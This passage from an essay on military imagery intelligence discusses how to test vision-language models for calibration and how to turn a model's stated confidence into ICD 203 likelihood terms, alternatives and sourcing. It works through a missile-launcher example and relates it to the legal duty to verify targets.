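Those who favor independent testing point to the consequences of a wrong identification. Whitworth told reporters that positive identification determines whether the government is correct or has to make "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation," according to DefenseScoop. Testers also cite the Department of Defense guidebook's warning that a model's behavior can change sharply between one test point and the next, so a few good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in untested conditions. The manual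 requires test data that a model's developers have never seen, because they know their own test data.

The two sides disagree most about whether use will reveal a model's mistakes. Operator feedback works well for obvious errors, such as a program crash or a nonsensical translation, but badly for imagery, because the analyst may never find out whether a vehicle identified as a T-72 was one. A model could misidentify vehicles for months without its users knowing there was anything to report. Fast feedback can therefore improve the interface and response time while leaving the model as overconfident as before.

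Calibration testing need not delay a new model for long. Checking three confidence labels in four conditions, with roughly 130 independent cases for each combination, takes about 1,560 labeled cases, which a model could answer in a day. Finding out what the vehicles in the images really were takes longer, but testers can do that before the model exists. They would have to keep the images secret and replace some of them regularly, or companies would learn to do well on that set alone.

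NGA's accreditation process takes 90 days, and the department's target for new models is 30, so the agency would miss the target each time if every update had to repeat the process. If updates were exempt, analysts could be using a model when only its earlier version had been accredited. A short calibration test could fit within the 30 days if the test images were already labeled, but an agency that starts collecting labeled images only when a new model appears will have to miss the deadline or skip the test.

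## Applying the analytic standards to a model's report

Suppose a vision-language model responds to a satellite image of a forest clearing with "Missile launcher, 92% confident." An analyst must turn that line into a report that meets ICD 203. The directive binds the analyst and not the software, so the model and the system around it must supply what the analyst needs to comply.

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, made an early attempt to apply the directive to software. Their scorecard rates an AI system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of the nine standards. They don't expect a tool with one narrow function to meet all nine. An image model, for instance, can do little to explain why a finding matters to a particular minister. The standards on sources, uncertainty, the line between information and judgment, and alternatives apply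 most directly to a single sentence about an image.

### Source, method or sensor

Analysts must describe their sources and methods, but people disagree about whether a model is a source or a method. The answer affects how much evidence a report appears to have.

A note on methods could record what an AI tool contributed, but McMahon points out that analysts may not know what that was. Software now sorts and searches so much material that a model may have shaped a finding long before the analyst saw it.

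*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the Special Competitive Studies Project and an Australian research institute, considers treating the model as a source. When nobody can fully explain a model's output, agencies might judge the model as they judge a human source, by its past performance and the setting in which it works. People would also spot-check random cases and look for other evidence that supports the model's findings.

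In imagery analysis, treating the model as a source risks double counting, because its answer is based on an image the report already cites. It is safer to treat the image as the source and the model as a method of reading it. SCSP's advice to judge the model by its past performance applies equally well to a method.

The model may also add a claim that isn't in the image, such as "this brigade received new launchers last year." The claim came from the training data, but nobody can trace it to a specific source. The analyst should find a document that supports it or leave it out.

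A report could also treat an accredited model like a sensor. Commanders rely on radar without asking how its circuits work, because testers have measured its errors. By the same reasoning, a report could simply name the model, as it names a satellite. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the Army War College, supports part of this view. It accepts tested, repeatable accuracy as enough reason to trust a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, since people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. It treats generative models used for intelligence analysis as a harder problem.

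Comparing a model to a sensor works best for an object detector with a fixed list of classes and a fixed cutoff. A vision-language model's accuracy also depends on how the user words the question. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff notes that a language model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same. Sensors also come with specifications, whereas NGA's accreditation is a review of methods and doesn't give the analyst an error rate to report. The case for treating a model as a sensor would be much stronger if each accredited model came with error rates for stated conditions.

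Whichever label an agency chooses, the same facts should travel with the answer. The examples here are invented.

| Fact | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time of the image | March 3, 09:40 | The vehicle may have left hours ago |
| Sensor, resolution and conditions | Optical, 50 cm, thin haze | A reader can't tell whether the image could support the claim |
| Model and version | Version 4.2 | The test record may belong to an older version |
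| Prompt and settings | "List any vehicles in this clearing," one run | A leading question may have produced the answer |
| The model's full answer | Saved text | A second run may give a different one |
| Test record | 140 right out of 200 | Nobody knows what "92%" means |
| Steps the machine performed | Software labeled the vehicle; an analyst checked it | A reader may take the label for a person's reading |

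Software can fill in nearly all of this. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that NGA puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" on fully automated products. The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine read the image, sent out the product or did both, and software generates it from information in the product. NGA hasn't released the full text, and Whitworth's public description covers what the machine did but not how often it is right.

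### From 92 percent to "likely"

The model's "92%" is an untested figure, and it is different from a level of analytic confidence. To get a likelihood from it, the analyst needs a record of how often similar earlier answers were correct.

Suppose the agency has 200 past reports in which this version of the model labeled a vehicle a missile launcher, on similar images, with a stated confidence of about 92 percent. Investigators later found out what each vehicle was, and 140 were launchers. The share right, p, is 140 ÷ 200, or 70 percent. The uncertainty from having only n = 200 cases is

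95% interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This comes to about 63 to 76 percent. The whole range falls within ICD 203's "likely" (55 to 80 percent), so the analyst can use that word even though the exact figure could be several points off. If the analyst had taken the model's 92 percent literally, they would have written "very likely," and a reader would have expected about one error in 12 such reports. The recorded error rate is nearly one in three.

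"Similar images" must also be similar in how common launchers are. Suppose launchers are half as common in this region, relative to the vehicles that resemble them, as in the 200 earlier cases. If the model otherwise behaves the same way, the odds of 140 to 60 become 70 to 60, a 54 percent chance, and the right term would be "roughly even chance."

An average over all 200 cases can also hide poor results in one group. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a speaker named Roth presented a form of conformal prediction that aims to include the true label 95 percent of the time in every group that engineers name in advance, even if the groups overlap. If an agency named "hazy images" and "vehicles under trees" as groups, a hazy image of a vehicle under trees would count in both.

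The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing probability words with calibrated numbers. It argues that AI makes it feasible to update these judgments continuously, which human analysts could never do at scale. ICD 203 still requires its own probability terms, so for now an analyst would print both the required term and the number from the scored record.

The analyst has to supply analytic confidence, in a separate sentence. The model's input is one image, so its output can't reflect whether an intercepted message mentions launchers or whether this unit tends to build decoys, unless someone includes that in the prompt. The interval of 63 to 76 percent describes how precisely 200 cases measure the model's record. It would be just as narrow if this clearing looked nothing like the earlier ones, so it isn't analytic confidence either. Here the analyst has one hazy image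 and no other reporting, so confidence is low.

### What the image shows and what it means

Readers should be able to tell information from judgment. McMahon uses the example of a surveillance report to show what this would require of an AI tool. The tool should be able to state that a driver went through red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. If it adds that this may have been an attempt to escape surveillance, it should mark the claim as an interpretation and cite a source that describes such behavior. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the interpretation has to change as well.

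For the clearing, the observation might be "a vehicle about 12 meters long, with a pale cylinder along its back, parked under trees." "Missile launcher" is a judgment, and "preparing to fire" would be a further one. Observation and judgment aren't fully separate, though. In a 50-centimeter image, a vehicle 3 meters wide is only six pixels across, so "cylinder" is already an interpretation of a few pale pixels. The analyst could write "what appears to be a cylinder," and should when the judgment depends on the cylinder.

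Each observation should link to a marked area of the image. Blasch and colleagues would rate a text tool "good" on this standard if it linked its summary to the source reports and came with documentation of the assumptions made in choosing the data and building the model. A marked area serves the same purpose as the links to source reports, since an analyst can see in seconds whether anything is there.

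That check can catch hallucinated details. The experiments with swapped descriptions showed that the description may also have little effect on the model's stated confidence. An analyst should therefore read "pale cylinder" as another claim to verify, since it may not be the reason the model wrote "missile launcher."

The report should also state its main assumption, that this clearing is like the places in the 200 earlier reports. If launchers are half as common here as in those places, the chance that one is present is close to even.

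Graphics need the same care. A May 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, and suggests overlays and pop-ups that show the uncertainty. For example, a crisp red box marked "LAUNCHER" could instead say "likely launcher, about 70%" and list the alternatives when a user selects it.

### Alternatives from the model's past mistakes

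Blasch and colleagues cite a blurred image as a case where a detection needs alternatives. McMahon adds that each alternative must be plausible, and that the tool must explain where the alternative's evidence, assumptions or reasoning is weaker than the main judgment's. A language model can write fluent explanations of this kind about almost any object, so the analyst needs a way to tell whether the alternatives are real possibilities.

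Suppose that, of the 60 wrong answers in the 200 scored reports, 40 were fuel trucks and 20 were decoys. The report can then give a fuel truck about a 20 percent chance and a decoy about 10 percent, based on the mistakes this model has made on similar images. The figure for decoys is probably too low, because any decoy that fooled the investigators was counted among the 140 correct "launcher" answers.

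The 20 percent estimate for the fuel truck is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale, because the two ranges share an endpoint. A sensible rule is for software to choose the less extreme term. "Unlikely (about 20 percent)" doesn't play down the possibility, and the number removes the ambiguity.

The analyst should then say what observation would settle the question. Suppose a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras is available. It would find a warm engine in 80 percent of launchers and fuel trucks but only 10 percent of decoys. It would detect a hinged launch arm on 90 percent of launchers and 80 percent of decoys, because decoy makers copy the arm, and would mistakenly report one on 2 percent of fuel trucks. To update the probability of each explanation, the analyst multiplies its old probability by the chance of seeing that sign if the explanation is true, then rescales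 the results to add up to 100 percent.

| What the drone finds | Launcher | Fuel truck | Decoy | Term for "launcher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drone pass yet | 70% | 20% | 10% | likely |
| Cold engine | 52% | 15% | 33% | roughly even chance |
| Warm engine | 77% | 22% | 1% | likely |
| Launch arm | 88% | 1% | 11% | very likely |
| Warm engine and launch arm | 98% | under 1% | about 2% | almost certain |

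The thermal camera nearly rules out a decoy but can't distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck, while the ordinary camera can distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck but not from a decoy. An analyst who asked only for "another image" might get one that didn't help rule out the more important alternative. The last row assumes that the two signs are independent for each type of vehicle, and a decoy with a heater inside would invalidate the calculation.

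### The finished report

An analyst who had all this could write:

> The vehicle in the northern clearing is likely (about 70 percent) a missile launcher. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because we have one hazy image and no other reporting on the site. The vehicle is about 12 meters long and parked under trees, with what appears to be a cylinder along its back. It could be a fuel truck (unlikely, about 20 percent) or a decoy (very unlikely, about 10 percent). If launchers are rarer in this area than in our past cases, the chance that this is one is closer to 50 percent. A drone pass with ordinary and thermal cameras would probably settle the question, since a launch arm and a warm engine together would indicate a real launcher. The optical satellite image was taken at 50 cm resolution through thin haze on March 3 at 09:40. Model version 4.2 labeled the vehicle, and an analyst checked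 the label against the image. In 200 earlier reports with the same stated confidence on similar images, the vehicle was a launcher 140 times, a fuel truck 40 times and a decoy 20 times.

The analyst leaves out the model's own figure, 92 percent, having already used it to find the right past cases. Printing it next to 70 percent would give a hurried reader two numbers to choose from. The figure should stay in the saved record, where an evaluator can find it.

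The 70 percent also reflects only the model's answer. If a reliable report placed a launcher unit nearby, the analyst would raise the likelihood and would have to mention that report in the explanation. The published likelihood is the analyst's judgment, based partly on the model's test record.

### The duty to verify a target

Uncertainty matters most when someone may attack the vehicle. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States hasn't joined that treaty but accepts a duty under customary law to take feasible precautions to verify its targets.

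The law doesn't set a minimum probability. Legal experts describe the standard in different ways, but generally ask whether the decision was reasonable, honest or both, given the information available at the time. Whether a commander may strike on a 70 percent chance therefore also depends on the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. A 1987 Red Cross commentary on the protocol says that commanders who have even slight doubt must call for more information.

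"Missile launcher, 92% confident" makes it hard for a commander to meet that duty, because it understates the doubt and gives no way to reduce it. The finished report says that a drone pass would probably settle the question, so a commander with a drone and time to use it would struggle to claim that further checking wasn't feasible. The decision might be different if the vehicle seemed about to fire and no drone could reach it.

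The alternatives also matter legally. A fuel truck may be civilian, and then the law forbids attacking it. If hit, it may also spread burning fuel to nearby houses, and commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of a strike. A commander who sees only the word "launcher" has no reason to consider the risk of fire. Even after approval, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, so someone has to keep watching for the signs listed in the report.

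Probability words in a model's report can be misunderstood because analysts and commanders don't share a vocabulary. Commanders speak of being "reasonably certain," while an analyst's "likely" can mean a 55 percent chance. The Defense Department has acknowledged that its operations and intelligence staffs use different standards for such terms.

The US air strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, shows how a confident assessment can mislead. The officer with authority to approve the strike heard that the team was "beyond reasonably certain" that a car matched the threat it was tracking. The car belonged to an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Air Force inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, among other factors. People misread the evidence, and no vision-language model is known to have been involved. If the team had been required to report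 the best innocent explanation and what would confirm it, the officer might have had something to check.

### Amending the rules or fielding first

McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, wants to add a paragraph to ICD 203's section on objectivity. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. They would remain accountable for the product. McMahon is concerned that people let a tool's judgment replace their own, as several studies of office workers have found.

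That principle is sound, but holding the analyst accountable is fair only if the analyst can find out how reliable the model is. Without the 200 scored cases, the analyst would be held accountable for a guess. The proposed paragraph also covers only analysts' judgments and leaves out the large volumes of data that AI processes beforehand. This gap matters for imagery because it excludes the models that select which images people see.

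McMahon also proposes two committees to anticipate failures. One would write scenarios for how an AI tool will enter intelligence analysis, and the other would work out how the tool could contribute to a mistake. The forest clearing would be a reasonable first exercise.

The May 2026 Cipher Brief essay focuses more on records. It proposes expanding the sourcing rules to cover the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model, and building these requirements into the tools. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), from the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, also recommends describing the prompts and separating the AI's contribution from the person's.

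The record should include every model the analyst tried and the reason for choosing the one cited. Leaving these out can lead to a serious error. Suppose an analyst tries three models on the same image, and only one reports a launcher. If the report mentions only that model, the reader misses two results that count against the judgment.

Pierson agrees that there is too little doctrine on machine confidence and how errors pass from one product to the next. She argues that agencies fall back on manual review because no doctrine tells them when they can rely on a machine. But her recommendations begin with fielding and end with doctrine. She compares the United States with France in 1940, which had more tanks than Germany but lost because Germany had organized its forces around a new way of fighting.

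Pierson supports testing. She wants models for targeting to be validated across sensors, conditions and time, and she wants shared test data that includes difficult cases and images without the object. She and McMahon disagree mostly about what should come first.

An agency needs to save a model's prompts, versions and stated confidence from the time it fields the model. Without these records, nobody will be able to work out a year later how reliable the stated confidence was. For example, the model might be right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 92 percent confidence. Saving the records takes some storage and delays nobody. Some of the doctrine, such as rules on wording, can wait until there are enough scored cases to show how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

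### Whether alternatives are decoration

A report that lists a fuel truck and a decoy looks careful whether or not anyone has thought about them, and there is some evidence that this appearance affects people. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the scorecard based on ICD 203 with two AI systems, one for visual screening and one for summarizing text. They built two versions of each system, one designed to score well and one designed to score badly. People generally gave the better-designed versions higher scores, and their trust in a system closely followed the score they gave it. But the researchers warn that a higher score may not mean people and the system perform better together. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a follow-up, reports the same pattern.

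A serious objection to any checklist is that following the standards could make people trust a model more without making their decisions more accurate, so they may accept more of its mistakes. Experience with human analysts isn't reassuring either, since SCSP notes that structured techniques take time and that people have challenged their value.

Evaluators can test whether the alternatives a model lists are informative. When the main label was wrong, they can count how often the truth was among the listed alternatives. They can also check whether vehicles given a 20 percent chance of being fuel trucks turned out to be fuel trucks about one time in five. A model that adds "possibly a decoy" to everything would fail the second test unless decoys were equally common everywhere. The Cipher Brief essay points out that AI can now test alternatives on a large scale. This makes such checks more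 important, because a model can produce 20 alternatives as easily as two.

The best evidence that the list of alternatives helps analysts would be a change in what they do after seeing it, such as requesting the drone pass more often when the label is wrong than when it is right.

### Too few known outcomes

The worked report depends on 200 scored cases, and few agencies will have that many for one model, one label and one level of confidence. If 14 of 20 cases are right, the share is still 70 percent, but the interval runs from 48 to 85 percent. That range overlaps "roughly even chance," "likely" and "very likely," so the analyst can no longer tell from the record which term to use.

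Analysts also have to decide how similar the past cases must be to the current one. Suppose only 30 of the 200 images were hazy, and the model was right on 15 of those. For a new hazy image, the more relevant figure is 50 percent, with an interval of 33 to 67 percent. This figure is less precise than the one for all 200 images, but it is also much lower, so the cautious choice is to report it with its range.

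If no test record exists, the analyst should say so in the report: "We have no test record for images like this, so the model's stated confidence doesn't show how likely the label is to be right." The analyst would then give a likelihood based on the image and the other evidence, as analysts did before they had models. This is less satisfying than a number, but it meets the standard, which requires analysts to explain uncertainty but not to have measured it.

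Agencies can build records through controlled exercises and SCSP's random spot checks, provided the labels come from independent evidence. An agency that followed up on five randomly chosen reports a week would have about 260 cases after a year, though it would have to divide them among the labels and conditions it cares about.

### When there is no time

A model answers in seconds, but a full report takes much longer. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes analysts who get a machine's results almost at once, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources. More documentation could lengthen that wait. Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, has the opposite concern. *Judgment Under tempo* argues that systems that reward speed gradually make restraint harder to sustain, and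 that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error.

Most of the report about the clearing takes no extra analyst time, because the software already has the image date, model version and prompt, and can look up the past record in a table. The analyst has to check the image, decide how much confidence the evidence deserves and choose the observation that would help most, all of which an analyst should do anyway.

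Agencies may adapt the standards to a deadline, so an urgent alert could be very short: "Likely missile launcher (about 70%), possibly a fuel truck or decoy. Low confidence: one hazy image, 09:40." The full record can follow later or be linked.

In Modern War Institute's *GEOINT for the Autonomous Battlefield*, Bacastow, a retired Army officer who taught geospatial analysis at Penn State, expects some products, including target-confidence scores and map layers that show uncertainty, to go straight to autonomous systems. Suppose a drone is programmed to request human confirmation whenever the score is below 0.90. It would request confirmation if it received the corrected score of 0.70, but not if it received the model's original 0.92. A human reader might notice the haze and hesitate over a score of 0.92, but the drone will apply its rule to whatever score it receives, so the score has to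 be corrected before it is sent.
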